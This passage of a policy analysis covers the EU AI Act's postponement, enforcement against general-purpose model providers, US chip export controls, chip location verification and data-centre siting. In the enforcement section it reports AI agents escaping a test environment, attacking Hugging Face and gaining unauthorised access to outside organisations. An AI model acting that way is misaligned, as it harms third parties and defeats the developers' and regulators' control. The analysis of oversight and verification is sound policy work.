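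The negotiators did not reach agreement until after April because they disagreed about how the Act should fit with product-safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

### Standards, competitiveness and American pressure

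The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and late national authorities. Legislators choose the reasons they put in a preamble, but this one has independent support because the standards were missing. Before the proposal, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, had opposed a delay while insisting that standards and authorities had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

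The Omnibus also makes changes that were not needed to give the standards bodies more time. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so AI that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts. It replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. It largely moves machinery out of the Act and into separate product rules. These changes fit better with a campaign to reduce costs for European business, and the preamble cites competitiveness and the burden on smaller companies in several places.

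Competitiveness arguments probably contributed to the delay as well. In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. By November the Commission had changed its position. The late standards alone cannot explain this change, because they were already late in July, although the deadline was closer by November.

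The evidence for American pressure is weaker. Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation in February 2025, and President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule. A successful American campaign would presumably have started with those rules. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, lists the Draghi report, the incoming Trump administration and the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the events that led the EU to reposition itself. The list is plausible, but it does not show how much each event mattered.

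### Repair or erosion

On one reading, the Omnibus repaired an unworkable timetable. Starting the duties in August 2026 would have made companies pay for compliance work they might have had to redo once the standards arrived. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The Omnibus also tightened the law by adding the ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

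On the other reading, binding rules on AI are weakened before they take effect. Colorado's legislature also postponed its AI Act, then replaced it before it took effect. A long gap between passing a law and applying it gives opponents several chances to change it, while few people yet have anything to lose from its repeal. Freitas-Groff's finding that policies persist once attention fades may not apply to laws in this gap, because the approaching deadline renews attention.

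The delay may also exempt some systems permanently. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, and this test applies to each type and model rather than to each copy. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption if regulators treat the changes as significant. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

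The repair reading explains the new dates fairly well, and the erosion reading explains the narrower definitions better. December 2027 will be a clearer test. If the standards are ready and legislators postpone the duties again, that will be hard to call a repair. If the standards are late again, choosing between the two readings will be as hard as it is now. The Commission planned to propose changes to the EU's general standardisation law in late 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, but those changes would probably come too late to help the AI standards.

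### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a Commission press release republished by 1848, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so it covers some models that those laws do not.

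The EU threshold is also easier to adjust. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold unless Parliament or the member states object, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the US Commerce Department only to raise its threshold.

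No harmonised standards exist for these models yet, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The chapter on safety and security requires developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework, similar to those several of them already had. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

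A company that refuses to sign a code of practice must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance in another way. Signing gives less protection than following a standard. The preamble to the Omnibus notes that codes do not create a presumption of conformity, although providers can rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate.

The experts finished the code in under a year, which shows that a law can take effect without standards. But they were writing for a few dozen companies with similar products. The high-risk rules cover AI uses ranging from lifts to loan decisions, and they affect far more companies, which often have no AI specialists.

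### The first enforcement steps

The duties on general-purpose models took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the 60-member panel on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement could begin.

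Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

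The Commission can impose large fines but has a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the model evaluation unit at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people in the whole AI Office work on AI safety. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders (summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026) point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

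The first real test came from two incidents during safety testing. In July 2026 more than 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asked all the leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. They all replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

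On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that officials had learned of some cases from the press. She said that formal investigations could follow, and that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A company cannot report incidents it has not noticed, so the EU would need some way to detect them independently.

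It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have argued this exemption covers the escapes. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market. This is a sensible aim for a safety law, but a company whose model escapes has not sold it, and a court could find that the exemption has no such limit. The Commission would probably have a stronger case against a company that later sold the same model in Europe.

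### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to regulate markets beyond its borders. In the de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU rules to their products worldwide because that is cheaper than making two versions. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments copy the rules into their own law.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as European consumers. Finally, companies must find it hard to separate what they do for Europe from what they do elsewhere.

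Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this theory to AI in a 2022 report, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, while the Act was still a draft. They examined similar conditions but gave more attention to how buyers and suppliers respond to regulation and to the cost of maintaining separate versions. Separate versions cost more when a rule affects an early stage of development, such as the choice of training data, than when it affects something added at the end. They expected the de facto effect for some of the Act's rules, especially those on high-risk systems from large American companies. They also thought companies already complying with EU rules might lobby their own governments to impose those rules on competitors.

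A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Let P be a company's profit in Europe before compliance, k the cost of complying there, c the extra cost of applying the same rule elsewhere, and d the cost of keeping a separate version. Compared with leaving Europe, the company gains

- with one product for the world: P − k − c
- with a separate European version: P − k − d

A company will apply the EU rule everywhere if doing so outside Europe costs less than keeping a separate version (c < d), and if its profit from the EU market before compliance costs exceeds the cost of complying both there and elsewhere (P > k + c). Take a company with P = 10 and k = 2. If the rule concerns safety testing during training, applying it elsewhere might cost only 0.5, while training a second model might cost 6. The company gains 7.5 from a single product and 2 from separate versions, so it tests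 one model for everyone. If the rule instead requires trained staff to review hiring decisions, c might be 3 and d only 1, so the company provides that review only in Europe.

### What developers and legislatures have done

Frontier models fit the first case, and the major signatories publish safety frameworks that cover their models worldwide. However, the EU did little to bring this about. Anthropic published its first framework almost a year before the Act entered into force, and the code's drafters borrowed from what companies were already doing. The EU more likely contributes by requiring signatories to keep a framework even if they lose interest in it. Published summaries of training data are a clearer example of the de facto effect, because people outside Europe can read them too.

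Companies can also separate markets easily by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta released image-interpreting models under a licence that gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, though the dispute was more about data protection than the AI Act. Apart from any lost business, the separation required little more than a paragraph in the licence.

Other legislatures have copied the Act's structure more readily than its strictness. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, but its fines are far smaller and the government promised not to impose them at first. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with similar risk categories in December 2024. Canada's comparable bill died in January 2025, and Japan chose a law without penalties. In the United States, Colorado's abandoned act came closest to the EU's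 high-risk rules, but CERRE places the newer laws in California and New York in the tradition of the Biden administration's AI policy.

The postponement may weaken the de jure effect further. Governments that want to know whether the high-risk rules work will have no results from Europe until 2028 at the earliest. By then some will have chosen another approach, and their companies will have adapted to it.

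### Setting terms for other countries' developers

The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* explains. Europe's influence therefore comes almost entirely from its buyers. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that total AI investment is $763 billion in the United States and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. If an American developer decided that selling in Europe was not worth the trouble, few European companies could replace it, and European users might blame the EU for the loss.

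The EU has tried to add diplomacy to its market power, with little success so far. France proposed a G7 working group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, but the United States would not join the other six members in a statement, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). On 1 December, EU ministers again called for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that EU officials hope the Democratic victories in the midterms will make an agreement more likely.

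A CERRE paper recommends a partnership with middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan, and also argues for moderate state control. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper, although it presents its views as the author's alone. The partnership recommendation fits the calculation above. Each country that adopts compatible rules adds to the profit a developer would lose by staying away. It also shrinks the market for a laxer version, so developers gain less from making one.

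Even a large coalition of buyers would have little influence over a developer that does not need to sell. The Act exempts military systems, and a company can use its most capable model for its own research long before offering it to customers. If AI systems come to do much of the work of building their successors, a developer might earn more by keeping its best model in-house than by selling access to it. Decisions made at that stage could have a lasting effect on who holds power, and the threat of losing European customers would do little to change them. Governments with authority over the laboratories or the supply of chips have more leverage there.

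## Chip export controls and the means to verify an international agreement

The United States has leverage that the EU lacks, because it can cut off developers in other countries from the most advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and the factories in Taiwan that make them rely on American technology. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, US law can cover a product made entirely abroad if its makers used a US design or US-designed equipment.

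The United States uses chip export controls mainly to slow China's progress in AI, but the controls also affect what countries could later agree on. Officials need to know where chips are to enforce the controls, and anyone checking an agreement to limit AI development would need the same information. But the controls also push China to make its own chips, and a tracking system built into American chips wouldn't cover them.

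### Four years of changing rules

The current controls date from 7 October 2022. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, as its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. The limit on chips depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS closed this gap a year later by dropping the test of connection speed, and added a limit on performance density so that buyers could not use more, smaller chips instead.

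In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. BIS evidently expected China to look for substitutes and tried to make them harder to build.

In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), complained that the rule set quotas country by country and covered mainstream products regardless of use. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule,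 and offered no replacement for 18 months.

That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule in January. Officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of refusing it by default. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples.

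BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but excludes Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, at about 36,000.

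Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, citing licensing records that a House committee chair released in November. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The shipments also depended on Chinese approval. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let H200s into the country.

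### November 2026

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them abroad. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it was unclear whether that covered a Malaysian data centre selling computing time to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese customers in this way has been illegal since 2023, but some companies built data centres on the assumption that it was legal.

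On 16 November BIS issued an interim rule to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if a data centre, or a group of linked ones, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other countries. Existing data centres above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the end user has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to this list, with a different exception.

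The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H200s would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but almost no frontier training. A Chinese developer could perhaps still rent smaller blocks of chips from many unconnected data centres, which would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running many copies of an existing one.

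A week after releasing the rule, BIS put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer, on its Entity List along with six other Southeast Asian firms. Suppliers now need a licence to ship them controlled technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes BIS's filing as citing a "significant risk" of diversion, which is not a finding that the companies diverted anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the Justice Department is running a criminal investigation.

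Enforcement was slow. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the inquiry began in 2024 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS acted.

The affair added momentum to several chip bills in Congress. Lawmakers were already moving to put three of them into the annual defence bill in July, when Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would further restrict the sale of chip-making tools to China, including tools from Dutch and Japanese companies.

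Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed the day before to include all three measures in the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland says the Overwatch ban would last 18 months or more, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent.

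Every reversal of chip export controls since 2022 came from the executive branch, which can change its own rules quickly. In November 2025, for example, it suspended for a year a rule that extended the restrictions on listed firms to companies those firms own (Federal Register, 2025), as part of a trade truce with China. If Congress bans sales permanently, a future president who wants to offer China chips in return for inspections will need Congress to agree first. A ban that expires would force a new decision, possibly at a useful moment.

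### Finding a chip with the speed of light

Officials can't rely on GPS coordinates from a chip's owner to tell whether the chip is still in Malaysia, because GPS is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank IAPS, puts the cost of the equipment needed to fake it at about $200. Satellite signals also often fail to get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

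A better method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. In the usual design, the message contains a fresh random number and the chip signs it with a secret key, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server then measures how long the exchange took. If the round trip took time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between the server and the chip satisfies

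d ≤ v × t / 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is within about 1,500 km. In optical fibre, light covers only about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit is about 1,000 km. A cautious inspector would use the vacuum figure, because a smuggler might send the signal part of the way by radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum.

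Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island province, is about 1,900 km away, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would prove very little, because the Chinese border is only about 150 km away. The reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond to rule out China. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. IAPS estimates that such methods can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the circumstances.

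Delays in a chip's reply can only make the chip look farther away than it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists indirect routes and network congestion among the causes. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. Over a dedicated fibre line with no congestion, a reply with a round trip of 6 milliseconds could come from 600 km away. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* concludes in an example that a chip with the same round trip must be within 100 km, but it corrects for typical delays, so its conclusion holds only for ordinary networks.

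In the most serious attack, someone extracts the stored key from a chip, puts a copy in a cheap computer in Malaysia, and sends the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

Physical inspections also have weaknesses. In 2026 prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A replica could not respond to a landmark server's location check. But a location check reveals little about a chip that is switched off in a warehouse,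 so Avellar and Grunewald recommend running remote checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

IAPS thinks a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald include it among measures that could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

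On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its location-tracking tool. The tool estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions that Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest because it wants to keep the customers it is checking, much like an AI auditor that depends on a handful of clients. Still, its announcement makes the Chip Security Act easier to pass and cheaper to implement, because nobody can now claim that the largest supplier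 is unable to track its chips.

### What an agreement would need beyond location

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, each would need answers to several questions about the other, and knowing where the other's chips are would answer only one of them.

| Question | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where is each known chip? | Timed replies to landmark servers | Someone may copy the key |
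| Who is using it? | Customer checks and audits of cloud providers | Shell companies can hide the real user |
| What is it computing? | Secure hardware that reports on the chip's use | Probably requires new chips |
| Are there any other chips? | A registry that starts at the factory, plus inspections and intelligence | Factories outside the agreement |

A registry would record each chip's serial number, buyer and declared location. Chips sold before it began would be hard to add, but if the world's computing power doubles every year, they would make up at most a sixteenth of it after four years. A registry is therefore much more useful if governments start it several years before they need it, and export controls give them a reason to do so even without an agreement.

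A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out. BIS's interim rule therefore pushes exporters to learn who owns and controls a data centre's customers. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. An agreement could use these records, but a government's own laboratories may not appear in them.

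The hardest thing to verify is what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and no state will let a rival read its models and data to check which they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a proposed solution called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a secure processor accompanying the AI chip could confirm that the chip had followed an agreed rule without revealing the rest of its work. If the processor were reliable enough, inspectors would no longer need to track chips, because they could trust the rule to hold wherever the chips were.

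No one has yet shown that such hardware would survive a determined government with physical access to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more modest version in which chips report their location, require periodic authorisation and lock themselves after tampering. It concedes that these features would reduce smuggling but not provide perfect security. That may be enough for export controls, which work if they make evasion expensive, but an arms-control agreement needs stronger security because a single hidden cluster could undermine it.

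Each side also has to trust the other. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China, after American lawmakers had called for chips to be tracked. Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to answer such fears. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. Chinese officials would want to inspect the design of the tracking system themselves, and probably help develop it, before accepting it as the basis for an agreement.

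### Chips that escape the count

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among chip-producing countries to require security features in every new chip. The proposal depends on all of the newest chips being made in member states. China is trying to make such chips outside that group, and export controls give it another reason to do so.

Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese AI chip in 2025, performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly four-fifths as many as an H200, and its memory is about a third slower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Part of the gap exists because SemiAnalysis counted chips that Huawei could assemble from parts it had obtained from Taiwan and South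 Korea before tighter controls stopped the supply.

Experts also disagree about the trend. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei produced about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia, and that this figure would fall to 2% by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved faster. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment firm, expected Chinese production to catch up with Chinese demand by 2028. Both forecasts could be right if China's demand stays far below America's, but they suggest different policies. Both are also at least a year old and don't account for the three bills now before Congress.

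The lower Huawei's true output was in 2025, the more the H200 approvals would have mattered. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, they would have about 5.6 times the computing power of Huawei's output that year by Kessler's estimate, but only 1.4 times by SemiAnalysis's.

Even Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips, though, is high enough to complicate verification. About 37,000 Ascend 910Cs, less than a fifth of that number, could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if they ran at 40% of their top speed. China could therefore lag far behind Nvidia in total output and still have enough unregistered chips for a secret training run of that size. A foreign observer might notice the electricity use or construction, but tracking software on American chips would not detect the run.

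It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused. Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry well before 2022, and Huawei had already launched its first Ascend chips by then. But the controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to put up with inferior hardware and adapt their software to it. Increasing returns may then make it harder to go back to Nvidia, as engineers' skills and software tools build up around Huawei's chips. If Washington later offered China trackable American chips as part of an agreement, Chinese developers might no longer need them.

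### Withhold, sell or bargain

Supporters of strict controls think that a lack of computing power is the main thing holding Chinese developers back. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to stop sales of the best chips, and Warren supports all three bills. Supporters argue that selling chips would close the gap today, and that Huawei will replace American suppliers as soon as it can anyway. China's reluctance to admit the H200 supports the second claim. If Beijing protects its own industry even when Washington allows sales, American exports won't do much to keep China dependent.

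Supporters of sales put more weight on the customers that American companies would lose. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) opposed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, arguing that they would harm the industry. Huang has long argued that the United States should want the world's developers to build on American technology. This argument was probably stronger in 2022, before Chinese companies had spent years adapting to Huawei's chips. Its supporters also need to explain how Washington would use developers' dependence on American technology. Nvidia earns revenue from each sale, but the United States gains no lasting influence if it allows sales without conditions and China can switch suppliers later.

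Another objection is that export controls damage cooperation. Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to hold their country back, and a government that believes this has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Hostility over chips doesn't rule out talks, since the two governments agreed to a new channel for AI incidents in September 2026, while the controls were in force. But sharing information about incidents requires much less trust than letting inspectors into a military laboratory.

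Better verification could reduce the conflict between these goals. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that it would let the United States achieve both. IAPS likewise expects tracking to reduce the need for bans on whole countries. This is convincing for sales to Malaysia or the UAE, where buyers may accept tracking as a condition of getting chips. It is less convincing for China, because the restrictions there concern who gets the chips, and tracking would only confirm that a Chinese company has them.

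The best diplomatic use of chip export controls might be to relax some of them in exchange for verification. The United States could offer chips that both sides had inspected and ask China to register its domestic chip production in return. It would have to make the offer while China still wanted American chips, and it would have to accept inspections of its own laboratories. A permanent ban or unconditional sales would leave little room for this bargain.

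### Who holds the count

Computing power can be counted today because so few companies produce it. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. A second supply chain in China or better training methods would make counting harder. If the computation required for a given ability halves every year, a training run that takes 37,000 chips now would take about 1,200 in five years, which would be much easier to hide. Inspectors could still watch the largest projects, which will keep needing far more chips than that, but they would gradually become unable to track abilities that once existed only at the frontier.

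The concentration that makes counting chips possible also gives a few people a great deal of power. If chips need regular authorisation to keep working, whoever issues it can shut down a competitor or another country's economy. In MacAskill's scenarios, a group that gains this kind of control for ten years might use that time to extend it. A registry that only records chips' locations carries much less of this risk, which is a good reason to keep tracking separate from any power to disable chips.

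*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses multiparty control, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start. If five of seven governments had to approve, no government could start a run alone or block one that the others supported. The arrangement would exclude everyone outside the seven, and the members might agree to protect their own position. A government could also seize the machines in a data centre on its territory and try to remove the locks that enforce the arrangement.

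## Local decisions on data centres

A government can inspect or seize only the data centres on its own territory, and local officials partly determine where data centres are built. In the United States, a developer usually needs a county or city to zone the land. The developer also needs water, often from a city utility, and a grid connection, which the electric utility and the regional grid operator arrange under state and federal rules. State commissions set most electricity rates. Cities, counties and states can offer tax relief.

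The White House framework of March 2026 would have Congress override many state AI laws, but it would leave decisions about where to build data centres to local authorities. In November Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, reportedly told CNBC that communities should decide on data centres, though Freedom Bunker could not find a transcript for its article *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026). A county board may therefore be able to refuse a company's data centre even if it has no say over how the company tests its models.

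But counties and cities get their powers from the state, and a developer can sue if they overstep. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Hill County, Texas, reversed its moratorium after a developer threatened to sue. In California, a court struck down Imperial County's moratorium in September 2026, and the county reinstated one the next month. *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (KPBS, 2026) reports that residents there also withdrew a proposed ballot measure because they could not afford to fight the developer's lawsuit. Some subjects are also outside a county's authority. *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers* (WHQR, 2026) reports that when the North Carolina county adopted its moratorium, one commissioner pointed out that the county had no power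 to enforce limits on electricity use.

### Who pays for the grid

Utilities recover the cost of new lines and substations from their customers over decades. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for a data centre and plans to recover it in equal parts over 40 years. If the data centre closes after five, other customers will probably pay the remaining $875 million. Regulators can prevent this by requiring the data centre to pay in advance, or to pay a minimum monthly bill however little electricity it uses. Under draft Texas rules described in The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a large project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and lose 80% of its remaining deposit.

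The formula for sharing transmission costs also matters. Texas has long divided the cost of its transmission lines according to demand at four peak moments each summer. A data centre that switches to its own generators at those moments can avoid most of the charge while using the lines for the rest of the year. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, required regulators to re-examine the formula and to make large new users contribute to the cost of connecting them, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott directed regulators to make data centres pay the full cost of their electric infrastructure, as his office announced in *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026).

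### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the state's main grid, and said no more could move forward until the audit was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put the queue to connect at about 474 gigawatts, some 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand was 91 gigawatts. A Texas governor can intervene like this partly because the grid lies almost entirely inside the state, so federal regulators have little authority over it.

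Developers often apply at several sites and use only one, so much of the queue was never going to be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". People who wanted Texas to build quickly therefore also had reason to want the audit.

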